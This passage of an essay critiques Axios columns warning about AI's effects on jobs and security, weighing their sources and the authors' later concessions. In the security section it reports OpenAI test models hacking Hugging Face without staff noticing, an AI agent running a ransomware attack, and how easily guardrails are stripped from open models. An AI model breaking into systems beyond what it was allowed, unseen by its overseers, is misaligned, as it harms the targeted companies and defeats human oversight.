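Other experts dispute the forecast. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, was unconvinced by it, according to MIT's *Nobel Prize-winning economist isn't convinced by Anthropic CEO's warning* (2026). Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who runs an online education company, went further in *AI Will Not Destroy the Job Market*. He called stories of mass unemployment "irresponsible and damaging" and compared them to the fears of nuclear power and overpopulation that led governments into bad policies. Ng also said AI companies might like such stories because they make higher prices seem reasonable. Business software usually costs $100 to $1,000 per user a year, but a customer who compares an AI product with a $100,000 salary may be willing to pay $10,000.

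Ng's comparison with nuclear power shows that exaggerated fear can do harm, but he gave no evidence that the AI stories had done any. He also has an interest in the matter, since he teaches people to work with AI and predicted a "jobapalooza" for those who learn. He pointed out that hiring of software engineers remained strong, but that is weak evidence about hiring of beginners.

### Cyberattacks and loss of control

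The security warnings have held up better. In March 2026 VandeHei and Allen reported that Anthropic was privately telling officials that its unreleased Mythos model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. One unnamed source said such an attack "could hit this year". The source didn't say what would count as large-scale, so nobody can check that part of the forecast precisely.

The underlying claim, that AI models would soon be able to break into well-defended systems by themselves, gained strong support in July. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing them. Axios (2026) relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed only after the FBI had heard about the breach, and a Bloomberg report that the models did in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks. OpenAI's researchers had switched off the safety guardrails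 for the test, so the incident is limited evidence about products on sale. But criminals could soon have similar tools, because experts told Axios that stripping the guardrails from a freely downloadable model is trivial and that such models would match OpenAI's within months.

In another 2026 case, which the security firm Sysdig named JadePuffer, an AI agent carried out a ransomware attack and rewrote its own attack code in 31 seconds. An analyst at the rival firm Expel told Axios that some details of the case were questionable. The November 2026 forecast of constant cyberattacks runs until May 2028.

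The Hugging Face breach is also relevant to the most extreme warning in the columns. In June 2025 VandeHei and Allen asked what would stop advanced models from "going rogue", and answered "Not much." A year later OpenAI's models attacked another company without OpenAI's staff intending or noticing it. But a break-in is far less serious than the end of humanity, to which Musk gave odds of up to 20% and Amodei 10–25%. The column gave no date more specific than "in coming years", and nothing that has happened so far can confirm or refute such odds.

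VandeHei and Allen's claims about what AI companies don't know are easier to defend. In "The scariest AI reality", also from June 2025, they said that the companies "don't know exactly why or how" their models work. This describes the present, and the companies admit it. It is also hard to dismiss as a sales pitch, because the companies are admitting that they don't fully understand their own products.

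### The case for printing the warnings

The columns' most prominent supporter was Barack Obama. On 30 May 2025 he shared the jobs column and one other article with his nearly 130 million followers, writing that they described "the rapidly accelerating impact that AI is going to have on jobs", according to *Barack Obama and Steve Bannon agree on something* (2025). A few days later, VandeHei and Allen wrote in Axios (2025) that Obama and others saw the interview as "vital truth-telling". His post doesn't go that far. In the quoted words, he vouched for the importance of the subject but didn't endorse Amodei's figures.

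Bannon took up the warning on his "War Room" podcast the day the column appeared, saying, "We have to get ahead of this" (Axios, *MAGA's AI juggling act*, 2025). He isn't an independent witness, because VandeHei and Allen had quoted him in the column. Still, Obama and Bannon agree on very little, and neither sells AI. Their support suggests that the column reached people a labour economist's paper would not have.

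The best argument for the columns holds even if the forecasts are unlikely to come true. Preparing for a disaster makes sense when its probability multiplied by the loss that preparation would prevent is greater than the cost of preparing. If the probability is 10%, the loss only has to be more than ten times the cost. Planning for a surge in unemployment costs little compared with meeting one unprepared, so a journalist who hears a credible warning at those odds has good reason to print it before the evidence is in. VandeHei and Allen made the same point by asking whether anyone would board an aeroplane that had a 10% chance of crashing.

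A source with a stake in a claim can still be right. Olson conceded this about Anthropic's warnings on Mythos, and the events of July suggest that the danger from such models was real. The Next Web made a similar point about Altman, who told Allen within four days that coming models would be "sobering for everybody" and that there had never been a better time to start a company. OpenAI needed people to believe both statements, and The Next Web judged that he was "probably right twice". Some of the people behind the warnings even acted against their own interests, and VandeHei and Allen counted at least ten who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology.

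All of this is a good defence of "What if they're right?", the June 2025 column about losing control of AI, which named the people making the estimates and gave their odds. Those odds are guesses, but readers could see who made them and decide how much precaution they justified. The defence is weaker for the jobs column, published less than three weeks earlier. VandeHei and Allen repeated Amodei's "could" in that column without giving odds, so readers couldn't tell whether he meant a modest chance of mass unemployment or a high one.

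## How VandeHei and Allen answered and what they changed

VandeHei and Allen appear to have published no correction to the AI columns and no formal reply to Morrow, Zitron or the other critics. The lack of a correction means little, because they quoted Amodei accurately and his forecast still has years to run. The lack of a reply is more surprising, because VandeHei devoted a whole newsletter to complaints about Axios's Trump coverage in February 2025, the week after a Mediaite writer published what the site's *Jim VandeHei Defends How Axios Is Covering Trump* called a "scathing column". VandeHei (2025) wrote in *Axios Finish Line* that most people, "even caustic critics, ask thoughtful questions". He has answered critics of his AI columns only piecemeal, in later columns and interviews.

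### "Don't trust us"

The first partial answer is in "Jobs crisis in plain sight", published by Axios in September 2025. VandeHei wrote "Don't trust us" and told readers to listen to Amodei, "who's building AI technology", and to chief executives who were cutting back on hiring. He and Allen had talked privately with 20 of them the week before.

Zitron had objected that VandeHei and Allen took the word of a man with AI to sell. VandeHei responded by recommending the same man, which didn't address the objection. Neither Morrow nor Zitron had accused anyone of making things up.

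Citing the chief executives is a better answer, because a company that only buys AI has less reason to exaggerate what it can do. But VandeHei was imprecise about what they had told him. He first wrote that all 20 were reducing their hiring ambitions "at the dawn of AI", which describes the timing. Two sentences later he made AI the cause, writing of chief executives cutting back "because of AI".

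VandeHei also quoted three executives. Andy Jassy of Amazon expected AI to shrink his corporate workforce "in the next few years". He was talking about his own company, which cut 14,000 jobs a month later, though Amazon also sells AI and has invested heavily in Anthropic. Doug McMillon of Walmart said AI would change "literally every job", which doesn't mean eliminating every job. Jim Farley of Ford said AI would replace "literally half of all white-collar workers in the U.S." VandeHei called this "almost the same thing" as Amodei's forecast, but Amodei was talking only about entry-level jobs. Farley's claim covers far more people, and running Ford doesn't give him any special knowledge of them.

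VandeHei conceded some uncertainty, writing "Maybe all these CEOs are wrong" and allowing that officials who expected AI to create new jobs in the long run could be right. He did not address whether his sources benefited from being believed.

### The lab rat's concession

In April 2026 the public radio programme *Here & Now* interviewed VandeHei about why he wants his children to use AI even though it threatens entry-level work (WBUR, *What an Axios co-founder has to say about AI*, 2026). In a column that month, VandeHei and Allen told readers to get young people using AI "now" and to encourage them to pay $20 a month for Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini. The advice is reasonable whether or not the jobs forecast comes true, but it also shows how easily a warning about AI becomes a reason to buy it, which was Olson's point about fear as a sales pitch.

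VandeHei made his biggest concession on 9 June 2026 in "Confessions of an AI lab rat", published by Axios. "Short-term job losses are overhyped," he wrote. He had spent a year using AI for an hour or two a day, feeding it business data and all his medical records. A year earlier, he had assumed that companies would use AI mainly to cut costs and staff, and Axios had done some of that. But over the previous three months, he had come to think the larger opportunity was in new lines of business that would have been uneconomic before. Axios was exploring three of them, and he expected the company to hire more people over time than he would once have guessed.

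He also called the gains to business overhyped "for now". Each of his executives had an AI agent acting as chief of staff, but the company repeatedly had problems with what the agents could know and share once they worked together. In most cases, he wrote, AI was "simply not ready for deployment at scale".

The lab rat column contradicts much of what VandeHei had written before. "A white-collar bloodbath" describes employers handing work to agents "almost overnight", but the column explains why they can't. It appeared less than nine months after he had described a jobs crisis "unfolding in plain sight". Yet he mentioned neither article and didn't say who had done the overhyping, so a new reader wouldn't have learned that he was one of them.

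The evidence for his new view is also thin, coming from one company and three unnamed projects. Altman and Amodei had both softened their talk about jobs in May, so it is hard to tell whether VandeHei changed his mind because of his own experience, as he says, or followed his sources.

VandeHei conceded nothing about the technology itself. He estimated, without citing a test, that AI outdoes 95% of people on nearly any topic, nearly all of the time. But he admitted that he related to stories of people in Silicon Valley caught up in a "manic AI fever", and that he was sleeping less and feeling more anxious. The same month, a media reporter at Variety asked on X, "Is anyone else starting to worry about @JimVandeHei?"

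CJR quoted that post in its August article and found VandeHei unapologetic. "I'm not delusional," he said, adding that he didn't have much time for "people who are AI deniers". The article also quoted his earlier remark that people who call AI overhyped are "on drugs or just not using it correctly".

VandeHei has a decent case against people who say the models can't do much, and the gains of 2026 have strengthened it. But many of the columns' critics don't say that. Someone can think the models are superb and still ask where the figure of one half came from, or doubt that employers will reorganise within five years. VandeHei himself had called both the job losses and the business gains overhyped in June. His remarks about deniers and drugs don't allow for that kind of doubt, and they don't address the question of sources.

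VandeHei was more welcoming of criticism in October, when *Axios ahead* (VandeHei, 2026) set out the company's plans for an AI-dominated media market. He said that some parts were controversial or rested on "our own assumptions", and added, "We welcome the pushback." He was inviting criticism of Axios's business plans, not the AI columns. Still, he labelled the prospect of "Einstein-level intelligence" for everyone as an assumption, and the jobs column would have been better if it had labelled Amodei's forecast the same way.

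### From jobs to cyberattacks

During 2026 the columns focused increasingly on security. The March column on Anthropic's Mythos model relied on unnamed officials and insiders. In June, VandeHei and Allen had a stronger source, a joint public warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was close. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the alliance said. Intelligence agencies have budgets to defend, but they don't sell AI models, and anyone can check what they published. The September column *AI's black box* (Allen, 2026) again relied on the AI companies, citing their admission that they can't fully control their models because they don't fully understand them.

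"AI 2027: The reckoning", published on 22 November, has the widest sourcing of the seven main columns. VandeHei and Allen wrote that they had talked to more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and cybersecurity, from "let-'er-rip AI accelerationists to shut-'er-down critics", who all expected constant and highly disruptive cyberattacks over the next 18 months. If people with opposing interests agree, that is stronger evidence than agreement among AI executives. But most of the 50 are anonymous, so readers cannot verify that they all agreed.

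One of the few named sources is Horacio Rozanski, chief executive of Booz Allen, who urged people to take "as many precautions as you can". His company sells cyber defence to the government, so he has a similar interest to Amodei's. The hedge fund Bridgewater is a more credible source, because it gave odds and a time frame and stands to lose money if its estimate is badly wrong. It said it was managing money on the basis of "a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilizing attack within the next year".

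VandeHei and Allen said that they were writing "neither to forecast nor frighten" and were only sharing what leaders say in private. This disclaimer fails because a statement that attacks "will be constant" for 18 months is a forecast, whoever made it first, and they chose to print it at the top of their column. The next day, in *Surviving chaos*, Allen (2026) published VandeHei's advice to other chief executives, including his remark to the Axios board that "our confident line of sight is six weeks, tops". VandeHei was talking about running a company, but the column's 18-month forecast called for the same modesty.

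### "Just believe them"

VandeHei and Allen came closest to addressing the charge about interested sources in "When reality shouts" on 24 November. They began by granting that people naturally assume business leaders and the powerful are "slightly full of it" and exaggerate what they can do. But they wrote that it was time for the media, the White House and Congress to believe those leaders about AI's capacity for harm, and that the companies had built something that "we don't understand and soon, if not already, can't fully control".

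Two of the column's three pieces of evidence for exempting AI executives from the usual suspicion are the executives' own on-the-record warnings and the "near-daily glitches at airports or banks". The warnings can't prove their own reliability. VandeHei and Allen had also written two days earlier that most of these failures seemed to come from companies and government trying to secure their systems. The glitches may be a side effect of preparing for AI attacks, but they don't show that anyone has lost control of an AI model.

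The remaining evidence is "our reporting about two dozen researchers inside these companies" who considered their AI too powerful to release. The number matches a scoop that Axios published the same morning, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which cited more than two dozen sources "familiar with the internal debates" at Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of those sources worked outside the two companies, but VandeHei and Allen described them all as researchers inside them, and linked the claim to their own column of 22 November instead of to her story. The error is small, but it makes the evidence look stronger than it was and deserves a correction.

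Mills's reporting also fits poorly with the instruction to "just believe them", because her sources didn't trust their bosses. Employees told her that executives no longer grasped how severe the risks were, and some feared their bosses would choose profits over safety. These employees are more persuasive than the executives because they all risked their jobs by talking, and any who hold company shares would probably lose money if the best models stayed unreleased. Their testimony supports the warning about AI, but it also gives readers a reason to be wary of the executives.

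VandeHei and Allen went on to recommend that Congress give AI its undivided attention in the short term, that someone in Washington force companies to put safety and cybersecurity first, and that leaders talk honestly with the public. They wrote that most leading AI companies "would gladly slow down a bit", and would accept oversight "with teeth", if their rivals did too. This claim flatters the companies, but Congress could test it by proposing such a rule and watching how they lobby.

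If Bridgewater's odds are even roughly right, they justify urgent spending on defence, whether or not people believe AI executives. VandeHei and Allen had a good argument for precaution but weakened it by relying on trust in those executives.

The open advocacy wasn't entirely new. In an undated television interview, probably from late 2025, VandeHei said of AI's effect on jobs that it "should be the only topic that Congress is thinking about". By November 2026 he wanted Congress to concentrate on security, and "When reality shouts" doesn't mention jobs. In his advice to chief executives the day before, VandeHei had praised leaders who change course publicly "with zero ego" and quickly explain why. His June column did some of that, but it ran under his name alone and in a different series. *Behind the Curtain* has never explained to its readers how much of the jobs warning still stands.

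VandeHei and Allen began the column by placing themselves among the people whom business leaders spin. Near the end, they counted themselves among those leaders, writing that "as business leaders, we're doing a spectacularly terrible job" of explaining AI.

### The rest of Axios

Other Axios journalists were more sceptical from the start. Two days after the "bloodbath" column, Axios (2025) led its AI+ newsletter with the headline "AI job cuts jump the gun" and said that in most cases AI tools weren't yet reliable enough to replace office workers. It reported that economists doubted Amodei because earlier predictions of ruin from the PC and the internet hadn't come true. It also reported, as Amodei hadn't, that unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 was close to 6%, compared with just above 4% for the whole workforce.

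In a May 2026 article, Axios accused the leading labs of "trading in hype and doom". It reported that Stanford researchers had found that the rise in unemployment since 2023 had come mostly in the sectors least exposed to AI, and that Uber's chief operating officer was finding AI costs "harder to justify". It concluded that "no one really knows" how the story will end. The editor's note on the article records an added comment from a source but no corrections.

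This refutes the crudest version of the access charge, that Axios suppresses criticism of AI companies to keep them talking to its reporters. Those reporters published these pieces under a chief executive who, CJR reported, boasted of telling staff that "you don't have a choice" about embracing AI. Wilkins (2026), in *Axios Partners With OpenAI to "Automate" Local Journalism*, read VandeHei's position as an ultimatum to his writers, but it evidently covers using the tools, not what reporters write about the companies. Allen promoted some of the tougher work himself. In his 24 November newsletter, *AI employees sound alarm*, Allen (2026) put Mills's scoop first and his own column second.

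But good reporting elsewhere on the site doesn't answer the complaint about *Behind the Curtain*, whose authors had these sceptical colleagues to draw on.

The clearest sign that Axios will anger a valued source came on 25 November, when Mills (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that a common view inside Anthropic was that people should hand "some decision-making power" to superintelligent AI. She quoted Amodei saying in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". She also included his remark that people should stay in charge in many cases, and a statement from Anthropic that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

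Amodei replied on X that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI, and that "it's absurd to suggest that I do" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He objected that the story had confused whether AI should govern society with whether it should carry out a task such as driving a car. Axios told Newsweek that it stood by the report, and it covered his rebuttal within hours in a second article (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

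Amodei had a point, since most of the remarks Mills quoted concern particular tasks. The exception is a passage in Amodei's 2024 essay where he imagines AI systems deciding how to distribute an economy's resources, which is much closer to governing.

The dispute is good evidence that Axios doesn't protect Amodei, but weaker evidence that it is independent of AI executives in general, because the story served his competitors. The critics it named from within the industry were Alexandr Wang of Meta and Altman and Dean Ball of OpenAI, which pays Axios. Amodei accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", and readers who discount his warnings because he sells AI should discount their reassurances for the same reason. Allen (2026) didn't help readers do this in *AI power struggle*, when he led his newsletter with the story that morning. He left out the word "some",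 so his readers were told of a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should simply "surrender decision-making power".
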